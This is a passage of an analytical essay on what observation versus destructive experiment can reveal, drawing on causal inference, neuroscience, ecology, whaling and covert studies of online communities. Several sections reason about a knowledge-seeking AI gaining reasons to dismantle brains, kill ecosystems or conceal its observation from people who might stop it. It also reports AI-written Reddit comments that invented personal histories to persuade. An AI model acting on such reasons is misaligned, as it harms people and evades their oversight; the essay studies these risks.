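Bareinboim and colleagues prove a *causal hierarchy theorem* about how far information from one level can be used to answer questions at the next. They represent a system as a set of variables, a rule that determines each variable from others and from background factors, and probabilities for the background factors. They assume finitely many variables and no feedback loops. If someone picks such a system at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that information from a lower level is enough to answer every question at a higher one. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every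 system there is another that would produce the same observations but respond differently to some intervention.

Watching can still reveal a cause when it is combined with assumptions about the system. Suppose that two neurons fire independently of each other, but the activity of a third is correlated with both. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel out exactly, the first two neurons must both drive the third. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that, without assumptions, substantive causal inference is possible only in a "meager" set of systems, meaning one that is negligibly small in a topological sense.

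The difference between doing something and imagining what would have happened otherwise matters most for knowledge of an individual. Suppose a perfect trial finds that half of the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half. Either would produce the same results. If a treated patient dies, she would have died anyway in the first case, but the treatment killed her in the second. A larger trial would not help, because her doctors would need to see the same patient, in the same condition, both with the treatment and without it.

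### How many experiments are needed

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every other variable it directly affects. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments it takes to find all the arrows among $N$ variables. In each experiment, researchers set some of the variables at random and observe the rest.

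Setting X at random shows whether X affects Y, but it hides whether Y affects X, because the experimenter alone now determines X. Researchers therefore have to test each pair of variables twice. In one test, they must set only one of the variables. In the second, they can either set only the other variable or leave both alone and see whether they are connected.

If researchers can set only one variable at a time, they need $N-1$ experiments in the worst case when there are more than two variables, and two experiments when there are only two. If they can set any number at once, they need only

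$$\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor+1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and passive observation counts as an experiment.

An example with eight variables shows why so few experiments are enough. The variables are numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment sets one of them and leaves the other alone. A fourth round, with observation only, completes the second test for every pair. Setting one variable at a time would take seven experiments.

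Setting many variables at once saves more experiments as the number of variables grows. For 1,024 variables, researchers need 11 experiments if they can set any number at once, 191 if they can set at most 16, and 1,023 if they can set only one. By the same formula, they would need only 37 experiments for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, but in most of those they would have to control about 43 billion neurons independently. The proof also assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback, and brains have many feedback loops. Each experiment must also include enough repetitions to establish exactly which variables are statistically independent.

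The formula is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to study a brain, but it shows that a few well-designed interventions can replace a great many simple ones. The calculation also assumes that the relationships among the variables stay the same between experiments, so researchers need either a system that recovers after each experiment or a supply of similar systems.

### Interventions that wear off

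A brief electrical pulse can make a neuron fire without doing lasting harm. Cooling a small area of the brain slows or silences its neurons, and warming it restores them. Researchers can therefore observe the same animal before, during and after an intervention. If its behaviour changes whenever they cool the area and returns to normal whenever they warm it, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. Randi's team switched on neurons in living worms with a flash of light, the effect of which also wore off.

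A *lesion* permanently destroys tissue. Researchers can compare the animal with how it was before, but they can't restore the tissue to see whether the behaviour comes back. The rest of the brain may also adapt, so the behaviour they see weeks later reflects both the damage and the adaptation. Deleting a gene causes a similar problem, because a mouse that has lacked the gene since conception may look normal if other genes have taken over its function. Geneticists can reduce this problem by breeding mice in which they can delete the gene in adulthood. They can also compare many closely related mice instead of testing the same mouse with and without the gene.

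Destroying an area called HVC on both sides of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing its learned song. This shows that the bird needs HVC to sing the song, but not what HVC does. In 2008, Michael Long and Michale Fee reported that a gentler intervention, cooling HVC, slowed the whole song while hardly changing its structure. This was good evidence that HVC helps to set the song's timing.

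Some questions require permanent damage. Researchers who want to know whether an animal can recover from losing part of its brain need an animal that has lost it. But many questions about what a part does need only a temporary intervention, if a tool can reach the part. An agent that wants to know what causes what therefore has a reason to interfere with a system, but not necessarily to destroy it.

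Temporary interventions can still cause harm. Surgeons may have to open the skull to insert the electrode or cooling device. In the 1960s, Graham Goddard found that brief daily stimulation of rats' brains, initially too weak to cause seizures, eventually caused them. The rats remained prone to seizures long after the stimulation stopped.

### Hidden states

An observer can know exactly how a system works and still be unable to find out what state it is in. In "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who has a complete description of a sealed machine but doesn't know its starting state, and can only give it inputs and watch its outputs. Moore showed that for some machines, the experimenter can tell any two starting states apart if those are the only candidates, but can't always identify the starting state when every state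 is possible.

A simplified machine, not one of Moore's own, shows how this happens. It has four possible starting states and two buttons, 0 and 1. When the experimenter presses a button, the machine displays a letter and moves to a new state.

| Starting state | Letter after button 0 | Letter after button 1 | Next state, after either button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | End |
| 2 | A | B | End |
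| 3 | B | A | End |
| 4 | B | B | End |

If all four states are equally likely, the experimenter starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Button 0 distinguishes states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, and button 1 distinguishes states 1 and 3 from states 2 and 4. Pressing either button gives the experimenter 1 bit, but it also sends the machine to the same end state wherever it started. After that, no sequence of inputs can recover the other bit. For example, an experimenter who presses button 0 and sees an A knows that the machine started in state 1 or 2, but can't find out which from outside the machine.

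Moore compared this kind of limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but it doesn't depend on quantum physics. Pressing a button destroys only information about the machine's starting state and doesn't physically damage the machine. In this case, an observer who could open the machine and read its state directly would learn both bits, so an agent that wanted to know the starting state would have a reason to dismantle it.

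With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press button 0 on one and button 1 on the other, and learn both bits without opening either. If a larger machine held 20 hidden bits, and each of its 20 buttons revealed one bit and erased the rest, the experimenter would need 20 copies. A single machine would work just as well if the experimenter could return it to the same starting state after each press.

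The copies must have the same state as well as the same design. Identical twins have almost the same genes but different memories, so an experiment on one can't show what the other remembers. The doctors whose patient died after treatment had the same problem, because another patient with the same disease was not a copy of her, and they couldn't restore her to her earlier condition.

Computer programs are much easier to study in this way. A programmer can save a program's state, try one input, restore the saved state and try another. Researchers could do the same with an accurate emulation of a particular brain. If such an emulation could be built, an agent would have an extra reason to dismantle the brain, because it would gain both a map and an emulation that it could copy and reset. The answers would apply to the original person only if the emulation matched that person closely enough,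 and nobody has yet emulated even a worm that closely.

### Learning without a reset

Moore's experimenter already knew how the machine worked, and a learner without that knowledge has a harder task. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), Rivest and Schapire imagined a robot exploring an unknown environment with finitely many states. The robot has a perfect model if it can predict what it would sense after any sequence of actions from its current state. It has to learn this model in "one continuous experiment (as in real life)", since it can't return the environment to an earlier state.

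Watching alone is a poor way to learn such a machine. Finding a machine of at most a certain size that fits a record of inputs and outputs is *NP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Other results suggest that even an approximate answer can be infeasible to compute. This problem differs from the one the causal hierarchy theorem describes, because the record might contain enough information and still take too long to interpret. Rivest and Schapire conclude that active experiments are indispensable for learning these machines.

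Their own method works best when no action turns two different states into the same one. On a Rubik's Cube, for instance, turning a face never makes two different arrangements the same, and four quarter-turns of that face bring the cube back to where it started. Their program learned a machine based on the cube, with about $10^{19}$ states, in about two minutes on an early computer, while visiting only about one state in 100 trillion. It could do this because it kept track of the different tests instead of listing every state. For example, a row of 10 switches has 1,024 states, but a robot that can see one switch at a time needs to track only 20 tests, two for each switch.

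The buttons on the four-state machine instead merge all the starting states into one, so the robot can't undo what it has done.

For more general machines, *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) had already provided a partial substitute for a reset. A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends up in. The learner can therefore tell when the machine has returned to the same state, and compare what happens each time. The method still needed a teacher to point out mistakes in the learner's model. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) showed how to learn without a teacher when a random walk visits every state reasonably quickly.

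A homing sequence identifies the state at the end of the experiment, so it can't recover a starting state that the experiment has erased. It also can't undo an irreversible change. Rivest and Schapire point out that a learner without a reset will eventually enter a part of the environment that it can't leave, and will then learn only about that part. For example, a robot that kills the animal it is studying can't return to a state in which the animal is alive.

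### Evidence from patients

Doctors sometimes have medical reasons to damage, stimulate or record from a human brain, and researchers can learn from the results. Scoville's operation on Henry Molaison is the best-known example. In 1957, Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported tests on Molaison and eight people with psychotic illnesses who had had similar operations. They found lasting memory problems when the surgeon had cut far enough back to damage the hippocampus and the cortex beside it. Comparing patients with larger and smaller removals made it less likely that illness alone had caused the problems.

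But Scoville had also removed other tissue from Molaison, so the case could not show that damage to the hippocampus alone was enough. Better evidence came from a man known as R.B., who developed memory problems after his brain lost part of its blood supply. After he died about five years later, Stuart Zola-Morgan, Larry Squire and David Amaral examined his brain. They reported in 1986 that the main damage was to one region of the hippocampus, on both sides of the brain. R.B.'s memory problems were milder than Molaison's. The two cases support a role for the hippocampus in forming memories, while suggesting that the other tissue Molaison lost also mattered.

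The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield used a reversible intervention. From around 1930, he operated on awake epilepsy patients in Montreal, touching the surface of the brain with an electrode to find areas he should avoid removing. Depending on where he touched, a patient's hand might move, a patch of skin might tingle, or the patient might be unable to speak until the current stopped. By combining results from many patients, he mapped the areas that control movement and receive sensations from different parts of the body.

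Penfield also found that stimulating the temporal lobe sometimes made patients hear music or relive what seemed to be scenes from their past. He believed the electrode was activating a stored record of their experience. In 1963, he and Phanor Perot reported such responses in 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated. The stimulation probably caused the experiences, since they began and ended with the current. The evidence that they were accurate memories is much weaker, because researchers could rarely check them against what had happened. The responses also came from a small minority of patients, all with epilepsy, and the current could have affected areas far from the electrode.

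Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in a patient's brain for a week or two to find where seizures begin, and patients can volunteer for experiments in the meantime. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) used such electrodes to record single neurons while eight patients looked at pictures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Because the researchers chose what to show, they could conclude that the pictures made the neuron fire, but without silencing it they couldn't tell whether the patient needed it to recognise Berry.

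Doctors choose where to put the electrodes for medical reasons, so researchers may wait years for a patient with electrodes in the area they want to study, and for some areas that patient may never come. Researchers must also consider whether epilepsy, or the drugs used to treat it, has changed the brain they are recording from. If they are studying people in general, they can reduce these problems by combining data from many patients and comparing the results with experiments on animals. An agent that wanted to know how one healthy person's neurons affect each other would learn much less from this approach, because no doctor would have a medical reason to put electrodes in that person's brain.

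## Ecosystems and institutions: studying systems that exist only once

Neuroscientists can compare many brains, but there is only one Antarctic Ocean and only one Linux kernel, the program at the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Experimenting on such a system risks damaging the only example. Researchers have done it anyway, usually on a small part of a large system or on a smaller system of the same sort, and some of the damage has healed much better than the rest.

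### Empty islands and a felled forest

Large islands usually have more species than small ones, and islands near a mainland have more than remote ones. In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson explained this as a balance between new species arriving and existing ones dying out, with the number of species settling where the two rates are equal. Species counts fit this theory, but they also fit others. Large islands may have more species simply because they contain more kinds of habitat. A single count also can't show whether the number has settled.

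Wilson and Daniel Simberloff emptied some tiny mangrove islands in Florida Bay of insects, spiders and other arthropods and watched the islands refill. Most of the islands had 20 to 50 species to begin with. *Experimental Zoogeography of Islands* describes how they covered each island with a tent and fumigated it with methyl bromide, a poisonous gas. They then searched six of the islands for new arrivals every 18 days for a year. According to Macmillan Learning's *Figure 45.15 The Theory of Island Biogeography Can Be Tested*, after two years the number of species was close to its old level on every island except the farthest, though the species were not necessarily the same.

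The return to the old number was good evidence for a balance, and no survey of undisturbed islands could have provided it. The experiment revealed less about how fast species replace each other. Wilson told the Academy of Achievement that he and Simberloff could not work out the turnover rate exactly. A species that arrived and died out between two searches would have left no record.

The fumigation also did not separate the effect of an island's size from the effect of its variety of habitats. To separate them, Simberloff cut sections off eight mangrove islands and counted the species again (*Experimental Zoogeography of Islands*, 1976). The islands lost species after they were cut, even though the remaining habitat was the same kind of mangrove as before, so area seems to matter by itself.

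Observers already knew that soil loses nutrients after loggers clear a forest but, as a case study from the National Academies Press explains, they could not tell whether the loss was large enough to affect later growth. In November and December 1965, ecologists at Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire, cut down all the vegetation in one valley and left the trees where they fell. For the next two years they sprayed herbicide to stop anything from growing back.

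In *Effects of Forest Cutting and Herbicide Treatment on Nutrient Budgets*, Likens, Bormann and colleagues (1970) report that the valley's stream carried 39% more water in the first year than it would have with the forest standing, and 28% more in the second. The concentration of nitrate, a nutrient that plants need, was 41 times its undisturbed level in the first year and 56 times in the second. In *Nutrient loss accelerated by clear-cutting of a forest ecosystem*, Bormann, Likens and colleagues (1968) calculate that the valley lost as much nitrogen in the first year as an undisturbed forest recycles in a year.

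Ordinary logging is less severe, because new plants soon start taking up nutrients again. The herbicide prevented this, which showed how much of the nutrients the living plants had been retaining. After the spraying stopped, the forest grew back, and the National Academies case study reports that lack of nutrients did not noticeably slow it. The experiment also answered the original question, at least for this forest, but only because the ecologists kept observing the forest after the damage.

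### The lake that lost its minnows

Sewage carries oestrogens into rivers, including the synthetic one in contraceptive pills. By the 1990s, biologists had found male fish downstream of sewage works that were making egg-yolk protein, and some had early-stage eggs in their testes. But the ecotoxicologist Karen Kidd told Science News, in *Fish Free Fall*, that it was still a big question whether these males could reproduce.

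Kidd, Blanchfield and colleagues (2007) tested this at the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, a group of remote lakes that the Canadian government had set aside for research. *Collapse of a fish population after exposure to a synthetic estrogen* reports their seven-year study of Lake 260, which covers 34 hectares. They observed the lake for two years, then added the pill's oestrogen three times a week from spring to autumn for three years, pouring it into the wash of a boat's propeller. This kept the concentration at about 5 or 6 nanograms per litre. They then stopped adding it and observed the lake for two more years.

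Within seven weeks of the first additions, male fathead minnows had about a thousand times as much egg-yolk protein as males in untreated lakes. By the spring of 2003, four of the nine males examined had eggs in their testes. The population collapsed in the autumn of 2002 because there were almost no young fish. These minnows rarely live past two and usually spawn in only one season, so two bad years in a row are enough to nearly wipe them out. The team's nets had caught averages of 180 and 50 fish per unit of effort before the experiment, compared with 0.1 in the fifth year after the additions began.

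The team treated only one lake, so to rule out coincidence they compared it with Lake 442, a similar untreated lake nearby. Minnow catches there ranged from 9.6 to 490 over the same seven years, so numbers can change fiftyfold without oestrogen. A fall in the treated lake would have been weak evidence by itself. The case is strong because Kidd and colleagues traced the damage from the males' livers to their testes and then to the missing young fish, and because untreated lakes in the area do not lose a whole year's young.

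Other effects would have been hard to find in a laboratory tank. Kidd, Paterson and colleagues found in *Direct and indirect responses of a freshwater food web* (2014) that the total mass of lake trout fell by 23–42%, most probably because the trout had lost their prey. Some of the small animals the minnows used to eat became more common.

The minnows recovered after the additions stopped. Blanchfield, Kidd and colleagues (2015) report in *Recovery of a Wild Fish Population from Whole-Lake Additions* that the males were normal again after three years, and that fish numbers and sizes had returned to their earlier levels in the spring of the fourth year. Genetic tests showed that the new fish descended from the treated ones and had not come from elsewhere.

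The experiment showed that oestrogen at this concentration can make a fish population collapse, but other fish and other waters may differ. Hamilton, Nicol and colleagues (2014), in *Populations of a cyprinid fish are self-sustaining despite widespread feminization of males*, used genetic data to study roach in English rivers that receive sewage, and found that the populations were sustaining themselves. Roach live longer than fathead minnows, which gives them more chances to breed. The dose may also matter. Wedekind (2014), in *Fish populations surviving estrogen pollution*, puts the usual concentration of the pill's oestrogen in surface water at around 1 nanogram per litre, although researchers have often reported higher values.

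### How many whales a question needs

Japan defended JARPA II, an Antarctic whale research programme that began in 2005, by arguing that some information about wild animals is inside their bodies. Since 1986 an international convention had in effect banned commercial whaling, but it let governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales a year. The programme's main aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and to model how whale species compete for food. Japanese scientists wanted stomach contents to show what the whales ate, plugs of earwax to show their age, and reproductive organs to show whether they were mature or pregnant.

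Australia challenged Japan's research whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court asked whether the programme's design and how Japan carried it out were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges did not assess whether the research was important or whether Japan had chosen the best method.

The judges accepted that some killing could pass this test, because both countries agreed that nobody can examine a living whale's organs or stomach contents. They also held that the convention does not make killing a last resort. Their objection was to the number of whales, and Japan's own calculations show why the number was so hard to defend. To detect a change in the share of mature females that were pregnant, starting from 90%, the scientists would need these samples:

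| Yearly fall to detect | Whales per year, 6-year study | Total | Whales per year, 12-year study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 9,702 | 213 | 2,556 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 3,978 | 87 | 1,044 |
| 2% | 348 | 2,088 | 45 | 540 |

The annual figures come from Japan's research plan, and the totals are those figures multiplied by the number of years. The pattern follows from the ordinary statistics of fitting a straight line. If researchers sample $n$ whales a year for $T$ years to detect a yearly change of $\delta$, they need roughly

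$$n\propto\frac{1}{\delta^2T^3},\qquad\text{so the total}\qquad nT\propto\frac{1}{\delta^2T^2}.$$

A longer study collects more years of data and gives the change it is looking for more time to build up, so doubling its length should cut the total number of whales needed to about a quarter. This is close to what the table shows. In the 1.5% case, which Japan chose, getting the answer in six years instead of twelve requires killing 2,934 more whales. Part of Japan's explanation was that it wanted to detect changes as promptly as possible. Impatience here increases the amount of destruction, whereas in the simple model of a knowledge-seeking agent it only made the destruction happen sooner.

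Japan used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales, and it never explained how it could model competition among all three on different timetables. It planned to take 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, though it had said it needed at least 131 of each to measure one of the central trends. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, and in most seasons it killed far fewer minke whales than planned. It then argued that smaller samples could give useful results if the study took longer or accepted less accuracy. The judges took this as a further reason to doubt that the programme needed 850 minke whales.

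They also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods more. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists satellite tags, small skin and blubber samples, photographs that identify individual whales, and recordings of their calls. These can show where whales go, how they are related and how many there are, but they can't replace examining the stomach. Japan said that tagging and tissue sampling were impractical for minke whales. A Japanese paper from 2007 also preferred killing because it could "recover the cost for research", since the convention allowed the sale of the meat.

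By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of those whales and did not address the programme's aims. The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan started a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

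The programme killed each whale it studied but barely disturbed the population. Japan concluded in its plan that the catch was too small to harm the stocks, and Australia did not claim otherwise. So a procedure can destroy an individual and only disturb the larger system it belongs to.

### Collecting the last few

When only a few animals are left, killing one to study it can damage the population. In 1844, hunters on an Icelandic island killed the last known pair of great auks, large flightless seabirds, to sell to a collector. In *Avoiding (Re)extinction*, Minteer, Collins and colleagues (2014) used cases like this to argue that biologists should be much more reluctant to kill specimens from small, isolated populations, which newly discovered or rediscovered species often have. They suggested using good photographs, sound recordings and small tissue samples instead.

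More than a hundred biologists, led by Luiz Rocha, signed a reply, *Specimen collection: An essential tool* (2014). They argued that hunting for meat, oil and feathers had doomed the great auk long before collectors took the last ones, and that biologists rarely take enough specimens to affect a population. They also pointed out that photographs often don't show the features that distinguish similar species. Their best argument was that specimens can answer questions nobody had thought of when they were collected. In the 1960s, for example, Derek Ratcliffe measured birds' eggs in British collections and found that the shells had suddenly become thinner in the late 1940s, which helped identify the pesticide DDT as the cause.

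Minteer's group responded that they had never wanted to end collecting. The two sides disagreed less about common species than about how much risk to take with rare ones when a biologist may not know how many animals remain. Biologists who only photograph a rare animal can't dissect it later, but they can collect specimens if the population recovers. As the egg collections also show, much of a specimen's value comes from being one of many gathered over decades, and a population of twenty birds can't supply that many.

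### People who know that someone is measuring them

People, unlike minnows, often behave differently because someone plans to observe them, an effect called *reactivity*. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used electronic counters in a Canadian hospital and found that people used the soap and hand-gel dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The auditor's records would have greatly overstated how often staff usually cleaned their hands.

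Measurement can also change an institution permanently. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how American law schools responded to a magazine's annual rankings. Some schools gave their own graduates temporary jobs, which raised their graduate employment rates. Those rates no longer measured the same thing as they had before the magazine started using them.

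A related problem arises when a government uses a model of the economy to choose a policy. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern in past data may disappear once the government tries to exploit it. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*.

Suppose that unemployment depends only on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

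$$u = 5-0.5\,(\pi-\pi^e),$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, all in per cent. For many years inflation has varied randomly around 2%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who studies those years will find that $u=6-0.5\,\pi$, which is exactly right for all of them. The formula predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country has higher inflation for nothing.

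Economists cannot identify the effect of the new policy from records of the old one, because expectations never changed in those years. The government could find out by trying the policy, but that would change the economy it wanted to understand. Lucas proposed modeling people's goals and constraints, which should change less than their habits when policy changes. Economists widely accept his logic but disagree about how much it matters in practice. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed studies that cited Lucas and found little evidence that the problem had spoiled the models in question.

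### Two covert experiments

Researchers can avoid reactivity by not telling people they are in a study. Two teams studied online communities this way, and in both cases the secrecy caused most of the damage.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the kernel's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it. In August 2020 Wu and Lu submitted a few patches under false names. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), describes three that each fixed a small bug while opening the way to a more serious one. If a maintainer approved a patch, Wu and Lu planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct version before the flawed one reached the kernel. Warning the maintainers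 would have spoiled the test by making them check more carefully than usual.

The paper presented the results as evidence that such an attack could work. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later disagreed, concluding that the developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. Three patches were too few to show much anyway. Even if all three had succeeded, Wu and Lu could have claimed with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of such patches would succeed, by the formula for destructive tests.

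In April 2021 another researcher in the group submitted some poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected that the group was experimenting on the developers again and banned contributions from the whole university. Volunteers then re-examined 435 of the university's earlier patches and found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Most of the others had already been corrected or no longer mattered. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. No flaw from their test had entered the kernel, but the maintainers had stopped trusting that patches from the university were made in good faith.

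The other experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some comments were generic, and some came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Others used another AI's guesses about the reader's age, sex, politics and other traits, based on the reader's earlier posts.

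The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that the personalised comments won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The gap is large, but it is not a clean measure of how well AI argues, because the researchers compared their comments with whatever other people happened to write, including brief or careless replies. The AI also invented personal histories, claiming in different comments to be a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Some of its success may have come from lies that most human members would not tell.

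The researchers told the moderators only after they finished, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Many were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators noted that OpenAI had already studied AI persuasion with old posts from the same forum, by asking paid raters to judge the arguments. That method could not show whether anyone would change their mind in a real conversation, which the Zurich team wanted to learn. But the forum's rules already required anyone who used AI to disclose it. The forum depends on members believing that they are talking to people who mean what they say, and they now have a reason to doubt this whenever a stranger argues well.

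### What breaking would add to watching

The islands recovered because insects and spiders could reach them from nearby, in one case across only two metres of water, and Lake 260 recovered because a few minnows survived. A slightly longer experiment might have killed those too, and the population could then have returned only if other minnows had entered from elsewhere. An agent that wanted to record every individual would have no reason to spare the last few, since each contains information that the others don't.

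Institutions recover from damage differently than ecosystems do, because their members remember it. What happened in Lake 260 didn't affect the minnows in Lake 442, so they remained a fair comparison. But maintainers of every other open-source project could read about the Minnesota patches and become more suspicious, and members of other forums could read about the Zurich experiment. An experiment on one institution can change the others that researchers might have used for comparison. Researchers also can't expect the same response if they repeat the experiment on the same institution.

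The largest systems, such as the world economy or the Antarctic Ocean, have no similar system to compare them with. An AI studying how one of them responds to a severe shock could compare it only with its own past, and Lake 442's fiftyfold swings show how misleading that can be. The AI could do better by making many small disturbances in different places, as the ecologists did with single lakes and valleys, although small experiments may miss effects that appear only when the whole system is under stress.

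If the AI wanted only a record of an ecosystem's present state, it would often do best to kill everything in it. The island researchers also used fumigation to check that their searches had found nearly all the species. To learn how an ecosystem behaves, the AI would need it to survive, because each disturbance shows only how the ecosystem responds to that disturbance. Felling the forest in the Hubbard Brook valley showed how the land loses nitrate without plants, but not how the same forest would respond to drought. The AI would have to let the forest grow back before testing that, so an impatient AI might settle for fewer answers or damage more valleys.

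Closing a court or a company would reveal much less about its present state than killing the animals on an island would reveal about the ecosystem, because an institution has no hidden tissue to expose. It consists largely of what its members know, expect and are willing to do for each other, and an AI could learn a lot of this by reading their files and asking them. In the simple model, the AI would have a reason to leave the institution alone, since it would learn little by dismantling it and could keep learning by watching. The exception is an AI that wanted to know everything in the members' heads, which would bring back the problem of scanning brains.

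An AI that only watched could still do harm, because reactivity gives it a reason to hide. If people knew it was recording everything they did, they might try to stop it, and they would behave differently, which would make its model of their normal behaviour less accurate. The Minnesota team concealed a few patches and the Zurich team concealed a few months of comments, but an AI with the goal of modelling an institution completely would have a reason to conceal its observation for as long as the institution lasted.

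## How well people can be predicted from the traces they leave

An AI trying to model people might not have to harm or deceive anyone, because people already leave many *traces*, which are records made without experimenting on them to get the data. If traces were enough to predict what people would do, an AI whose only goal was prediction would gain little by dissecting anyone.

Different traces cover different parts of a life:

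- *Writing and recorded speech* show what someone thinks, or at least what they were willing to tell a particular audience. Some people write every day and others hardly ever do.
- *Purchases, phone records and computer logs* show what someone did, often to the second, but rarely why.
- *Medical files and official registers* can cover a whole life, including illnesses, jobs and marriages, but with long gaps between entries.
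- *Photographs and video* show how someone looked and moved on the occasions when a camera was there.

Most of the good evidence comes from surveys, interviews and experiments, so it doesn't directly test how well ordinary traces predict people. A two-hour interview covers much less of a life than years of email, but an interviewer can ask about things that people seldom write down.

How well a model predicts people also depends on what it has to predict. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tax. A model might predict that 55% of voters will support it, or that Ana is more likely to support it than Ben. It might also predict what Ana, who has never lost a job, would do if she lost hers the week before the vote. A model can get the 55% right without any information about Ana.

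### Predicting averages

Language models are already fairly good at predicting averages. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, and compared its answers under different conditions to predict 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), put the correlation at 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. But the predicted effects were systematically too large,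 and the correlations were lower for a second set of 15 very large studies.

Models can also predict how a population will divide on an ordinary survey question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. On new questions, about 5% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with about 3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model. On opinion surveys, the small model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model that used only demographic facts.

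### Telling people apart

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's records, without the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would. They revised the study in 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

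Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent they were. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
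| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. The best simulation here scores 92% by that measure, while giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

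Other researchers have found much weaker results when the new questions differ more from the old ones. They used *digital twins*, language models that are given a detailed record of one person and answer on that person's behalf. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

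In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. They scored each twin from 0 to 1 by how close its answer was to the person's. The twins averaged 0.748 and a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the other 500 or so answers hardly improved the score. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

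The twins did somewhat better at ranking people. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even their averages were poor, and Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying roughly ten real people would have been as accurate.

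The two teams disagree partly because they calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues calculate them across people for each question, and point out that Park's team calculated them across questions for each person. Park's method can give a high correlation even when a model cannot tell people apart. For example, if nearly everyone rates themselves as more kind than anxious, a model that predicts this for everyone will do well on each person.

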